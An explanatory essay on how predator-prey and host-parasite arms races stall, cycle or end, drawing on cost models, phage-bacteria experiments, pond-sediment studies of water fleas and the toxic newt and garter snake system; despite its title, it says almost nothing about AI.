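# How coevolutionary arms races end in nature, and what that implies for competition in AI

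## What a coevolutionary arms race is and what counts as its end

A coevolutionary arms race is a process in which two populations evolve in response to each other and their traits escalate. Predators get faster, which favours faster prey, which favours even faster predators. Biologists borrowed the name from military competition between states, and they apply it to predators and prey, parasites and hosts, plants and the insects that eat them, and rivals within one species. People now also use it for contests in computer security and among the companies that build AI. In nature such races rarely escalate without limit, and biologists have spent decades working out what stops them. Whether their findings apply to AI depends on what drives a race and on what has stopped when someone declares it over.

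### The parts of an arms race

Cheetahs and their prey, an African antelope called the impala, illustrate most of the vocabulary. An animal's *fitness* is its success in leaving surviving offspring, compared with others of its own species. *Selection* acts on a trait when individuals differ in it and the difference affects their fitness. Slow impalas die young more often than fast ones and so leave fewer offspring. If offspring also partly inherit their parents' speed, the next generation is a little faster on average, and this happens without any need for foresight.

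*Coevolution* is evolution in which each of two parties changes in response to changes in the other. Impalas and cheetahs can coevolve. Drought can also change impalas, but that is not coevolution because the weather does not evolve in response. Coevolution continues as long as there is *reciprocal selection*, meaning, in this example, that differences in speed among impalas affect which impalas survive, and differences in speed among cheetahs affect which cheetahs eat well enough to breed. If one side loses that variation, or the variation no longer affects survival or reproduction, that side stops responding. An *arms race* is coevolution in which an improvement on one side selects for a counter-improvement on the other, so that traits escalate.

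The biologists Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, describe such a contest through a single quantity that both parties can shift, here the probability z that the cheetah catches the impala. If x is the cheetah's speed and y the impala's, one common way to write it is

z = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

When a cheetah and an impala are equally fast, the cheetah has a 50% chance of catching the impala. If the cheetah is two units faster, its chance rises to 88%. If impalas then gain two units as well, the chance falls back to 50%, even though both animals run faster than their ancestors did. Queller and Strassmann compare the pair to two climbers tied together on different peaks, each dragging the other down as it climbs.

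### Dawkins and Krebs's classification

In 1979, the British biologists Dawkins and Krebs gave the idea its standard form in *Arms races between and within species*. They classified arms races in two independent ways, as asymmetric or symmetric and as between species or within one. In an asymmetric race, the two sides have different roles, such as attacker and defender, and improve different traits. In a symmetric race, similar competitors all improve the same trait.

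| | Between species | Within one species |
|---|---|---|
| **Asymmetric** | Cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks | Queen and worker ants, over investment in offspring |
| **Symmetric** | Probably unimportant, because competitors tend to diverge | Males competing with other males |

The cuckoo was their main example, partly because it is so puzzling that host birds are very good at spotting a cuckoo's egg but very bad at spotting the nestling that hatches from it. Ants raise a different difficulty because queens and workers share a gene pool.

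Dawkins and Krebs also proposed a reason why one side might pull ahead. An impala that loses a chase dies, while a cheetah that loses one misses a meal and can try again tomorrow. Selection should therefore act more strongly against slow impalas than against slow cheetahs, and the prey should out-evolve the predator. They called this the life-dinner principle, after the fable in which the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner.

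It is an attractive argument, and it often fails. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, accepted that the stakes of a single chase are lopsided but asked how often each animal takes part in one. Predators are usually scarce and prey abundant, so a given impala may seldom face a cheetah, while every cheetah has to hunt again and again. Dawkins had named this counterweight the rare-enemy principle in 1982, but nobody seems to have put the two principles into one model of predators and prey. In the model of McLean and colleagues each predator attacks *a* times per unit of time and succeeds with probability *p*. There are N_y predators and N_x prey, which die of unrelated causes at rates μ_y and μ_x. Hunger adds *b*/(*ap*) to the predator's death rate, so *b* measures how badly failed hunts hurt it. Selection on the prey is stronger only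 when

b < (ap)² × (N_y / N_x) × (μ_y / μ_x)

Suppose a predator attacks once per unit of time, succeeds half the time, and has the same background death rate as its prey. With ten prey to each predator, *b* must be below 0.025 for the life-dinner principle to hold. With a hundred prey to each predator, the threshold drops to 0.0025, and even a fairly hardy predator is then under stronger selection than its prey. Studies of food webs also count against the principle, since traits for catching food typically evolve faster than traits for avoiding capture. The principle is best read as a tendency that holds when all else is equal, which is seldom the case between predators and prey.

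Dawkins and Krebs listed four ways an arms race can end. One lineage may drive the other extinct. One lineage may reach an optimum, a trait value from which any small change lowers its fitness, and so keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a mutual local optimum, where neither gains from a small change, though a better arrangement might exist further away. They thought flowers and bees had done this. Finally, the race may cycle continuously without reaching a stable end.

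### What stops when a race ends

Cycling is an odd item in a list of endings because coevolution continues after escalation has stopped. The word "end" can refer to either process stopping.

Experiments with phages, viruses that infect bacteria, show why the difference matters. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reviews early work on a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In a full cycle, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phage then evolves a way around it. These experiments ran for between half a cycle and one and a half cycles before a bacterium appeared with an altered surface molecule that the phage could not attach to, which apparently ended the race.

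Another phage that infects the same strain normally attaches to one particular protein on the bacterial surface. An extensive arms race began only after this phage evolved the ability to use a different one. The change took four mutations, acquired one at a time, and Brockhurst and Koskella (2013) note in *Experimental coevolution of species interactions* that it also depended on certain resistant bacteria evolving first. An observer who stopped watching after the third mutation could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the bacteria had won permanently.

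For the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations, the soil and leaf bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* resists an ever wider range of phages, and its phage Φ2 infects an ever wider range of bacteria. Both ranges then level off, but the common types of bacteria and phage keep changing, because the phages adapt to whichever bacteria are common and so give rare types an advantage. Biologists call this *fluctuating selection*.

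Selection can also fade because one side is too far ahead. McLean and colleagues built a second model in which the faster animal wins each encounter and speeds vary within each species. When the two species' average speeds are equal, a small gain in speed makes a large difference to the chance of a kill. When the averages are four standard deviations apart, the same gain has less than 2% of that effect for either species. In many runs, the gap never grew that large. It settled at an intermediate size, and the success rate then stayed constant even though both species could keep getting faster. The model leaves out the drawbacks of speed, so nothing in it would stop that increase.

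Conflict can continue after selection has stopped. Queller and Strassmann point out that if living cheetahs hardly varied in speed, selection on speed would have stopped, but cheetahs would still chase impalas. An observer therefore can't tell from a chase whether the arms race is still going on.

### The Red Queen

When both sides keep changing but the success rate stays the same, biologists speak of the Red Queen, the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the metaphor in 1973 to explain a pattern he saw in fossils, that a group's risk of extinction does not depend on its age. The fossil pattern remains controversial, but biologists still use the idea that species must keep evolving because their enemies do, while their fitness does not improve on average.

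This is a claim about fitness, whereas escalation is a matter of traits, and the two can come apart. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, separate three forms of Red Queen coevolution:

- In the escalatory form, the outcome depends on the difference between two traits along one line, such as speed against speed, and selection pushes both upward. This is the arms race proper.
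- In the fluctuating form, the outcome depends on a match, as between a key and a lock, and usually on a few genes. A parasite that can infect only one type of impala spreads while that type is common. Rarer types then gain ground, and the parasite population shifts towards them in turn.
- In the chase form, many traits are in play and the victim evolves away from the exploiter in whatever direction is open. Impalas might turn more sharply or feed at other hours instead of running faster, and cheetahs would evolve after them.

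Weapons and defences keep growing only in the escalatory form, and even there escalation may reverse if extreme traits do more harm than good. The forms also mix, as in the *Pseudomonas* experiment, where coevolution passed from one form to another. Usage of the terms varies. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* (2014), on a single-celled host and its parasite, reserves "Red Queen" for the fluctuating form and contrasts it with arms races, as do many papers on phages.

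Brockhurst and colleagues add that a particular pair of enemies coevolves only for a time. The parasite may drive its host species extinct, the host may evolve to shed the parasite, or the parasite may die out because hosts have become too sparse. Parasites that can move to a new host species avoid dying out, and both the parasite and its new host are then likely to evolve rapidly.

### How biologists tell these states apart

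Testing the two sides against each other year after year is a poor way to tell whether they are still evolving. If parasites infect the hosts of their own time about as often now as they did a decade ago, perhaps neither side has evolved, or perhaps each has matched the other's adaptations. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* (2015), a study of microbes on tree leaves, describes this problem and the usual solution, the time-shift experiment. Researchers preserve samples of both sides as they evolve, often by freezing them, then revive the samples and test one side against opponents from its past, present and future.

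Under escalation, phages from later generations infect a given bacterial population best, and those from earlier generations infect it worst. Buckling and Rainey found this pattern in the early generations of *Pseudomonas* and phage Φ2. Under fluctuating selection, parasites are adapted to the common hosts of their own time and do worse against hosts from much earlier or later. If neither side has changed in the traits that affect infection, infection rates don't depend on when the samples were taken. This last result can't distinguish a race that is over for good from one that a rare mutation could restart.

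Past generations of wild animals can seldom be revived for experiments, but pond mud preserves some of them. Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues, in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), studied the water flea *Daphnia magna* and a bacterium that castrates it, both of which leave dormant stages in the sediment. They cut two cores from a Belgian pond into two-centimetre layers, each spanning roughly two to four years, and revived fleas and parasites from them. Then they exposed the fleas to parasites from the same layer, the layer below and the layer above. Average infectivity was 0.65 with contemporary parasites, 0.55 with past ones and 0.57 with future ones.

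This is the hump expected under fluctuating selection, but it was small. The overall effect was only just significant, and it came from the core with three parasite samples per layer; the core with one sample per layer showed no significant effect of the time shift. Infectivity showed no overall rise over the decades of the record, but the parasites became more harmful, with more recent ones producing more spores and reducing the water fleas' fertility further. In one pond, then, one trait of a parasite fluctuated while others escalated, which suggests that whether the race has ended should be judged trait by trait.

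The spacing of the samples also affects the results. Each layer of mud mixes some ten to twenty generations of fleas. When Decaestecker and colleagues simulated the contest, parasites from the near future were the most infective when they looked at single generations. Averaging over eleven generations moved the peak to contemporary parasites, and averaging over more obscured the cycles. But over a short period, Buckingham and Ashby (2022) warn in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, fluctuating selection can look like steady escalation, so a brief experiment that reports an arms race may have recorded only the rising part of a cycle.

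To test whether the opponent's evolution drives the change, experimenters run a control in which they keep replacing one side with ancestral stock so that it cannot evolve. Brockhurst and Koskella describe such a test with the phage Φ2, whose genome evolved twice as fast against evolving bacteria as against bacteria that were kept from evolving. All these methods work only if both parties survive long enough to sample. In *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community* (2025), only one of the bacterium–phage pairs coexisted for the full eight weeks, and the researchers could characterise coevolution only in that pair.

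The biological evidence covers six broad outcomes. The growing burden of escalation can lead to a stalemate or to cycling. One side can evolve a barrier that the other cannot overcome. One or both sides can go extinct. Parasites can become milder, and some parasite-host relationships become mutualisms, which benefit both species. Where populations live in separate patches, local contests can collapse while the species persist overall. Similar competitors can reach a limit on the trait they share, or diverge until they no longer compete for the same thing.

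## Rising costs: stalemate and cycling

Speed, armour and toxins use up food and energy that an animal or plant could have put into reproducing. Escalation therefore helps only while the benefit of each further step outweighs this loss. After that, a race can settle into a *stalemate*, in which neither side gains by escalating further but both keep using food and energy to maintain their weapons or defences. It can also cycle, with defences building up until they use too many resources and then declining again.

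### How costs produce a stalemate

In the model of the cheetah and the impala, a cheetah of speed x catches an impala of speed y with probability

z = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

As the cheetah gets faster, z rises at a rate of z(1 − z) per unit of speed. That rate is highest, at 0.25, when the two animals are equally fast. It shrinks as one pulls ahead, but it never reaches zero. So if speed had no drawbacks, a faster cheetah would always catch more impalas, a faster impala would always escape more cheetahs, and both species would keep getting faster.

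Now suppose that speed has a price, and that the price rises with the square of the speed:

- predator's fitness = z − 0.05x²
- prey's fitness = 1 − z − 0.05y²

The numbers are illustrative and do not come from real animals. With these costs, a little extra speed costs the cheetah 0.1x per unit. When both animals have speed 1, extra speed brings in 0.25 per unit and costs 0.1, so both species keep getting faster. At speed 3 it still brings in 0.25 but costs 0.3, so slower individuals do better. The push on each species stops where gain equals cost:

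- for the predator, z(1 − z) = 0.1x
- for the prey, z(1 − z) = 0.1y

The left-hand sides are the same, so x must equal y. At equal speeds z is 0.5 and the left-hand side is 0.25, which gives x = y = 2.5.

The cheetah catches the impala half the time, as it would if neither species had evolved to run faster, but their speed lowers each one's fitness by 0.05 × 2.5², or about 0.31, from 0.5 to 0.19. Both would be better off slow, but selection will not make them slow again, because a slightly faster cheetah among slow ones leaves more offspring.

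According to the life-dinner principle, an impala loses more from a capture than a cheetah gains. We can add this to the model by doubling the prey's loss from capture, which makes the prey's fitness 1 − 2z − 0.05y². The prey's condition becomes 2z(1 − z) = 0.1y, so impalas end up twice as fast as cheetahs.

| | Predator's speed | Prey's speed | Chance of capture | Predator's cost | Prey's cost |
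|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has raced | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Stalemate with equal stakes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Stalemate when capture costs the prey double | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The impalas gain only half a unit of speed over the equal-stakes case. Most of their lead comes from cheetahs slowing down, because against such fast prey a little extra speed raises the chance of a kill by only 0.15 per unit, which no longer justifies the resources it takes. The impalas win most chases but still put more into speed than before. Queller and Strassmann make the same point about human theft, whose costs include locks, alarms and guards as well as the stolen goods.

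Reducing the burden of a given level of weaponry can increase the burden each species bears in a stalemate, because both arm more heavily. If the multiplier in the equal-stakes case falls from 0.05 to 0.04, both species settle at about 3.1 instead of 2.5, and the burden on each rises from 0.31 to 0.39.

### When a race settles and when it cycles

Costs do not always lead to a fixed point, a pair of trait values at which both sides stop changing. Bergelson, Dwyer and Emerson (2001), in *Models and Data on Plant-Enemy Coevolution*, review a model by Sasaki and Godfray of an insect and its parasitoid, a second insect whose young grow inside the first and kill it. The host survives if its immune system seals off the parasitoid's egg, and the probability of this follows the same S-shaped curve as the cheetah's chance of a kill. Resistant hosts lay fewer eggs, and parasitoids that are good at overcoming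 resistance survive less well. In this model, resistance and the ability to overcome it can both swing between low and high levels indefinitely.

The size of the costs is one thing that decides between the two outcomes. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, modelled hosts that can resist a narrow or broad range of parasites and parasites that can infect a narrow or broad range of hosts. Broad resistance lowers the host's birth rate, and broad infectivity lowers the parasite's rate of transmission. As they reduced the cost of resistance, the model passed through four outcomes:

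1. When costs are high, both sides keep their ranges as narrow as possible.
2. At somewhat lower costs, both settle at an intermediate range, or several types with different ranges coexist.
3. At lower costs still, the ranges cycle.
4. When costs are very low, both ranges rise to the maximum.

In the third case, resistance and infectivity rise together until the fitness cost of resistance exceeds its benefit to the host. Less resistant hosts then do better. Once they are common, parasites no longer need a broad, costly infectivity range, so infectivity falls too. Resistance then becomes advantageous again, and the cycle repeats. Larger populations shift the model's outcome in the same direction as lower costs, because hosts meet parasites more often and gain more from resisting them.

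How fast each side evolves also matters. In one common type of model, as Bergelson and colleagues explain, a population's average trait changes in proportion to both how steeply fitness rises with the trait and how much heritable variation the population has. Two species under equally strong selection can therefore evolve at very different speeds if one has much more heritable variation than the other.

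In the cheetah model, the two species can cycle if the cost of speed falls further. With the prey's loss still doubled and the multiplier on both costs reduced to 0.02, gains and costs balance at a predator speed of about 2.2 and a prey speed of about 4.4, with a 10% chance of capture. But the predators' balance is precarious, because cheetahs slightly faster or slightly slower than average both do better than the average cheetah. If cheetahs start to get faster and impalas respond quickly, the impalas restore the gap and the extra speed is no longer worth its cost. If cheetahs evolve more than about six times as fast as impalas, the response comes too late and the two species cycle. Cheetahs speed up, impalas follow, cheetahs slow down because the cost of their speed has become too high, and impalas then slow down as well. The cheetahs might instead split into a fast type and a slow type,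 which this calculation leaves out. With the original multiplier of 0.05, both stalemates in the table hold however fast either side evolves.

Other models put the boundary elsewhere. Bergelson and colleagues describe one by Dieckmann and coworkers in which predators do best when their body size matches that of their prey. The outcome depends on how many predators are born for each prey eaten. When that number is between 0.05 and 0.098, body sizes settle. Between 0.098 and 0.148 they cycle, provided the prey reproduce fast enough, and above 0.148 they settle again, at one of two possible pairs of sizes. Theory therefore gives much stronger support to the general claim that costs stop endless escalation than to any forecast of what a particular pair of species will do next.

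### The *Pseudomonas* experiments

The best experimental evidence comes from the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its phage Φ2. The standard method is to grow the two together in six millilitres of broth and move 1% of the culture into fresh broth every 48 hours, which allows about seven and a half bacterial generations per transfer. Harrison, Laine and colleagues (2013) used this method in *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*. Researchers freeze samples along the way for time-shift tests.

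Buckling and Rainey reported the early escalation in 2002. A mutation that made bacteria resistant spread through the whole bacterial population, then a mutation that restored the phages' ability to infect them spread through the whole phage population, and the sequence repeated. Because each side kept most of its earlier gains, the bacteria came to resist a wider range of phages and the phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria.

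Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, examined a longer period. The review *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025) gives its length as sixty rounds, or about 450 bacterial generations. Hall and colleagues combined infection tests with sequences of the gene for the phage's tail fibre, the part that probably determines which bacteria it can infect. The arms race gradually slowed, while fluctuating selection continued throughout and accounted for a growing share of the change.

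The populations might have slowed down because they ran out of useful mutations, or because the fitness costs of further escalation became too high. Hall and colleagues favoured the second explanation, and one observation strongly supports it. Dennehy (2012) points out in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* that some of the populations contained phages that could infect every bacterium and bacteria that could resist every phage. Mutation had produced the extreme types, yet average resistance and infectivity levelled off at intermediate values.

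Biologists understand these costs fairly well in bacteria. The resistance mutations alter lipopolysaccharides, large molecules on the cell surface that the bacterium needs for other purposes, and Koskella and Brockhurst report that the altered molecules work less well. In *The Evolution of Specificity in Evolving and Coevolving Antagonistic Interactions*, Poullain, Gandon and colleagues (2008) measured a cost of broad infectivity in individual phages. Phages that infect many types of bacteria seem to grow more slowly, but nobody has worked out exactly why.

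Other bacteria show a similar shift, though the timing varies. In *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum*, the arms race lasted from transfer 2 to 10, and fluctuating selection dominated from transfer 12 to 30. The same paper cites an experiment on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in which one of three communities was in an arms race and the other two showed fluctuating selection.

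### Changing the price of resistance

If costs end the race, changing them should change how it ends. Lopez Pascua and colleagues tested this by growing *P. fluorescens* with Φ2 for twelve transfers, with six populations in rich broth and six in broth with a tenth of the nutrients. Resistance has a lower fitness cost for well-fed bacteria. It also benefits them more, because rich broth supports more bacteria and phages find them more easily. From each population, the researchers took twenty bacteria and twenty phages at each of six dates and tested every phage against every bacterium, a total of 14,400 tests per population.

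Five of the six populations in rich broth showed the signature of an arms race, compared with two of the six in poor broth. In three of the poor-broth populations, resistance and infectivity ranges rose and fell without any overall trend. Broadly resistant bacteria evolved in poor broth, but types with narrower resistance often replaced them, which is the cycle the model predicts. The pattern late in the longer experiment was a little different. According to Koskella and Brockhurst, the oscillating types there differed in *which* opponents they could resist or infect. That kind of specialisation explained less than 1% of the variation in the nutrient experiment.

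The result does not separate the two effects of nutrients. Rich broth lowers the fitness cost of resistance and also makes resistance more useful, and both effects probably contributed in this system. Experiments in soil raise the same problem. The same bacterium and phage showed fluctuating selection from the start in soil, where Lopez Pascua and colleagues note that broad resistance has a much higher fitness cost than in rich broth. But *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution* (Gómez, Ashby and Buckling, 2015) reports that mixing the soil produced an arms race. Mixing exposes bacteria to more phages and so raises the benefit of resistance. Escalation therefore depends on the fitness cost of resistance relative to its benefit, and a change in either can restart it.

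A comparison of six phages that attack *P. aeruginosa* comes closer to isolating the effect of the drawbacks of resistance. Some of these phages attach to pili, hair-like structures that the bacterium uses to move, and others attach to lipopolysaccharides. Bacteria can resist the first group by growing fewer pili, but then they swim badly. According to Jdeed and colleagues, the phages that attach to pili produced fluctuating selection, while those that attach to lipopolysaccharides produced arms races.

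Harrison and colleagues tested what happens when the costs keep changing. They switched populations between rich broth and broth a tenth as strong after every transfer, every two transfers or every four, and kept others in broth of a constant, intermediate strength. Each treatment had six populations and ran for sixteen transfers. Resistance evolved most slowly in the populations switched after every transfer. Those populations also ended with the narrowest resistance, though that difference was only borderline significant. Resistance evolved faster with switches every four transfers than under constant conditions.

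A second experiment suggested why. In rich broth with phages present, a favoured bacterial type needed an average of 3.5 transfers to take over the population. In poor broth, no type took over within ten transfers. So one transfer in rich broth is too little time for a resistance mutation to spread before conditions stop favouring it, while four are usually enough. An arms race can stall this way even though each step would be beneficial in the long run.

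Escalation can also stop on one side only. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, grew *P. fluorescens* with either of two closely related phages or with both, using twelve populations per treatment over twelve days. With one phage, both the bacteria and the phage escalated. With both phages, the bacteria quickly evolved resistance and then stopped improving, while the phages' infectivity kept rising. This is probably because the bacteria could not resist both phages with the same mutations, though the loss of fitness from further changes to the cell surface may also have held them back. The experiment was too short to show whether the bacteria would have caught up later.

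### Cycling outside the laboratory

The best-known field evidence for cycling comes from Belgian pond mud, from which Decaestecker and colleagues revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites. Parasites were slightly better at infecting water fleas from their own time than those from earlier or later layers. This fits fluctuating selection, but it doesn't show whether costs drove the cycling, because two explanations predict the same result. The costs of broad resistance may have risen until the population shifted back to types with lower costs, as in the poor broth. Or infection may have depended on a match between parasite and host types, in which case no host type is better or has higher costs overall, and cycling can happen without rising costs.

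Phages and bacteria from horse chestnut leaves are a second example, over months instead of decades. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that the phages were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and did worse against bacteria from four months earlier. In an arms race, the phages should have kept their ability to infect the older bacteria. Queller and Strassmann add a wild Australian flax and the fungus that attacks it, using samples that researchers had stored over time. *Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity* also lists water snails and their parasitic worms.

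These studies show fluctuating selection more often than laboratory experiments do. Higher costs in nature would explain the difference, since wild bacteria usually have less food than bacteria in broth. Experiment length may also contribute, because many laboratory experiments stop after a dozen transfers, when *P. fluorescens* is still escalating.

When types do cycle, the timing may indicate which side is adapting faster. Jdeed and colleagues suggest that phages should do best against the bacteria of their own time if the phages adapt faster, and worst if the bacteria do. In the soil experiments, the bacteria resisted phages of their own time better than past or future ones, so the bacteria seem to have been adapting faster.

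### Are the costs large enough?

All of this depends on costs, and Bergelson and colleagues objected that modellers usually assume them. They compared the models with data on plants and the insects and microbes that attack them. In an earlier review, Bergelson and Purrington had found that resistance to pathogens significantly reduced the fitness of unattacked plants in 56% of studies, while resistance to plant-eaters did so in only 29%. Where resistance reduced fitness, it did so by at most about 20%.

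The models also assume that costs rise in a particular way. Bergelson and colleagues plotted fitness against resistance for nine traits in wild plants. The data were noisy and the curves often fit poorly, but fitness generally fell as resistance rose, and it tended to fall faster at higher levels of resistance. The squared cost in the cheetah model has this shape, so the first small increase in speed has almost no cost. Some plants were fittest at an intermediate level of resistance even without enemies, which seems odd but agrees with several of the models.

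The models' assumptions about the benefits of resistance had less support. None of the graphs of damage against resistance had the shape that most models assume, and in one, more resistant plants appeared to suffer more damage, presumably because of noise. The paper concluded that the data gave the models little support. But hardly anyone had designed an experiment to test the models, and the studies had not controlled for differences among the insects.

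Phage researchers have found costs of resistance more consistently. Dennehy cites fourteen studies that found a cost and five that found none in at least one case, with two studies on both lists. He also argues that laboratory experiments miss some costs. The bacterium *Pseudomonas phaseolicola* can escape the phage Φ6 by losing its pili, which does it no harm in a flask. In nature it uses its pili to cling to leaves, so the same mutation would probably be disastrous. Experiments can miss costs in plants too. Bergelson and colleagues describe a wild mustard whose pollinators avoid highly resistant plants because their flowers are less attractive, a cost that an experiment without pollinators would not detect.

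This reply is reasonable, but it can be overused. If researchers who find no cost can always assume that it will turn up somewhere else, no result could count against the theory. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed the conditions and the race changed as predicted, such as the comparison of rich and poor broth.

Small measured costs are also weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because a race stops when the cost of the next improvement exceeds its benefit, however little the earlier ones cost. In the cheetah model, the cost to each side at the stalemate is 0.31, which is more than the largest costs in the plant studies. If costs instead stayed near zero at first and then rose steeply, the race could stop at the same speed with a far lower cost to each side. To test this, researchers would have to measure how fitness changes as defence varies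 around a population's current level, because comparing resistant with susceptible plants gives only the total cost.

The largest gap in the evidence is how much an attacker's adaptations harm the attacker itself. For microbes that infect plants, Bergelson and colleagues found too little data on this to compare with the models. Some of the microbial genes that let a plant detect an invader also help the microbe grow or cause disease, so a microbe that loses them to escape detection should do one or the other less well. At the time of their paper, nobody had measured this effect in the field.

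## One side moves out of reach

Even when the drawbacks of escalation are not growing, a race can stop because one side gains an advantage the other cannot match, no matter how useful matching it would be. The best-known example in the wild is the garter snakes of western North America, some of which eat newts poisonous enough to kill a person.

### Toxic newts and resistant snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha* carry tetrodotoxin, the poison found in pufferfish, in their skin. Nerves and muscles run on electrical signals. These signals depend on sodium channels, which are proteins in the cell membrane that open a pore to let charged sodium atoms into the cell. A tetrodotoxin molecule plugs the outer mouth of the pore. The signals stop, and a poisoned animal is paralysed and usually dies. The most toxic newts contain up to 14 milligrams of tetrodotoxin, enough to kill 10 to 20 people.

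Common garter snakes resist the toxin mainly through changes in the sodium channel of their muscles. Replacing a few of the channel's 1,875 amino acids near the pore makes the toxin bind less tightly. Snakes in California and in the Pacific Northwest evolved this resistance separately, though both started with the same replacement. *Large‐effect mutations generate trade‐off between predatory and locomotor ability during arms race* (Hague, Toledo and colleagues, 2018) reports the concentration of toxin that blocked half of the snake channels produced in frog eggs. It was 50 nanomolar for the ancestral channel and 65 for a channel with the first replacement. For a Californian version with four replacements it was 13,000, or 260 times the ancestral value.

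Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, asked where the two species still exert selection on each other. They measured the toxin in 383 newts from 28 localities between British Columbia and southern California, and combined the results with existing data on 2,449 snakes. Researchers measure a snake's resistance to tetrodotoxin by timing its crawl along a track before and after injecting it with the toxin. Hanifin and colleagues could therefore estimate how fast an average adult female snake from each place would crawl after swallowing any of the newts sampled there.

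The study counted a locality as matched if at least some of its newts would slow the snake to between 15% and 85% of its normal speed. Below 15%, the snake is helpless or dead and the newt escapes, while above 85% the snake is unharmed and the newt dies. If every newt in a place falls above 85%, a newt with slightly more toxin still dies and a snake with slightly more resistance gains nothing, so reciprocal selection stops even if the newts are very toxic.

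Ten of the 28 localities were mismatched, and the snakes were ahead in all ten, but an arms race seems to have run and then stopped in only four of them. In the other six, the newts have little or no toxin, and the snakes are about as resistant as related species that have mostly never lived with toxic newts, so these populations probably never entered the race. The four are all in California, where moderately to highly toxic newts live alongside the most resistant snakes known. Because these four localities lie in only two regions, the San Francisco Bay Area and the central Sierra Nevada, and their snakes are related, Hanifin and colleagues conclude that snakes escaped in this way once or perhaps twice.

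The life-dinner principle would have favoured the newts. But a snake that picks too toxic a newt can also lose its life, which may explain why selection on the snakes was so strong. The newts have not reached a physical limit, since those at Benton, Oregon, are even more toxic, and the snakes there have not escaped. Hanifin and colleagues think the snakes escaped elsewhere because their resistance can rise in very large steps. They attributed one Californian population's extreme resistance to a single amino-acid replacement. The later work on the four-replacement channel suggests a few steps instead of one, but the genetic change is small either way. Once the snakes are that resistant, a little more toxin does not save a newt, so selection by snakes can't rebuild the newts' defence gradually. The newts would need a large jump in toxicity, or immigrants from a more toxic population.

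The study shows where selection could be acting now, and the evolutionary history is inferred from that one snapshot. Some localities contributed as few as two newts. The mismatches are firmer evidence than the matches, because if no local newt can slow a snake, selection through the toxin is almost certainly absent, while a match shows only that such selection is possible.

### Do the newts respond to the snakes at all?

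Across the 28 localities, more toxic newts tend to live with more resistant snakes. Biologists had usually interpreted this correlation as a sign that each species had adapted to the other. In *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey*, Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020) tested that interpretation at nine sites along 611 kilometres of Washington and Oregon. They compared toxin and resistance with the local climate and with how closely the populations are related, which they measured using genetic markers that selection probably does not affect.

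Newts and snakes were matched at all nine sites, although at every one the average snake was somewhat more resistant than the average newt was toxic. Snake resistance varied with newt toxin, which explained 49.6% of its variance, but not with snake ancestry. Newt ancestry explained 81.5% of the variance in newt toxin, and once the analysis allowed for ancestry, snake resistance explained no more of it. Toxin and newt ancestry also changed in nearly the same place from north to south, with midpoints 19 kilometres apart, whereas the midpoints for snake resistance and snake ancestry were 310 kilometres apart.

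This does not contradict the earlier study, because the sampling left out California, where all four probable escapes are. But it does change what a match means, because snakes that adapt to their local newts will produce matched traits even if the newts never respond. Hague and colleagues still think that an arms race produced the extreme toxicity of newts in central Oregon, and that interbreeding then spread toxic newts' genes into places where snakes exerted little selection. Their data aren't enough to settle this, because ancestry, climate and distance all change together from north to south and are hard to separate with nine sites. When the analysis allowed for climate first, the effect of ancestry was only marginal.

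If the newts do respond poorly, the reason may be how they acquire their toxin. Nobody had identified the genes for it when Hague and colleagues wrote, but making a similar poison, saxitoxin, involves up to 26 genes. If many genes each add a little toxin, newts arriving from less toxic places can easily dilute a local improvement. Bacteria on the newts' skin also contribute to the toxin, according to *The skin microbiome facilitates adaptive tetrodotoxin production in poisonous newts*, so a newt may not pass on its toxicity reliably. *The Genetic Architecture of Venom Resistance* (2026) suggests that differences in genetic complexity between the two sides could partly decide who wins arms races in general, because a mutation is less likely to improve a more complex system.

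### What resistance costs the snakes

The snakes' lead has made some of them slower. In 2018 Hague and colleagues compared the crawling speeds of 172 newborn snakes with their channel genes. In California, snakes with two copies of the four-replacement version were slower than snakes with the ancestral channel. In the Pacific Northwest, where resistance is less extreme, genotype made no detectable difference to speed. Resistance therefore seems to slow snakes only late in the race, which fits the pattern that produces a stalemate, where each further gain brings a larger drawback.

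del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels of predatory snakes*, traced the cost through the muscle. They put the same four replacements into a rat's sodium channel and found that each open channel conducted 54% less. Three replacements from a second resistant species, the aquatic garter snake, reduced conductance by 29%. Muscles from resistant common garter snakes twitched with about a fifth of the force of muscles from sensitive ones, and in the aquatic species with about a third.

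Both research teams found that resistance makes the channel work less well, but they disagree about part of the mechanism. Hague and colleagues found that the channel with four replacements needs a stronger electrical stimulus to open, while del Carlo and colleagues found no such change. The rest of the protein may explain the difference, since one team used a snake channel and the other a rat channel.

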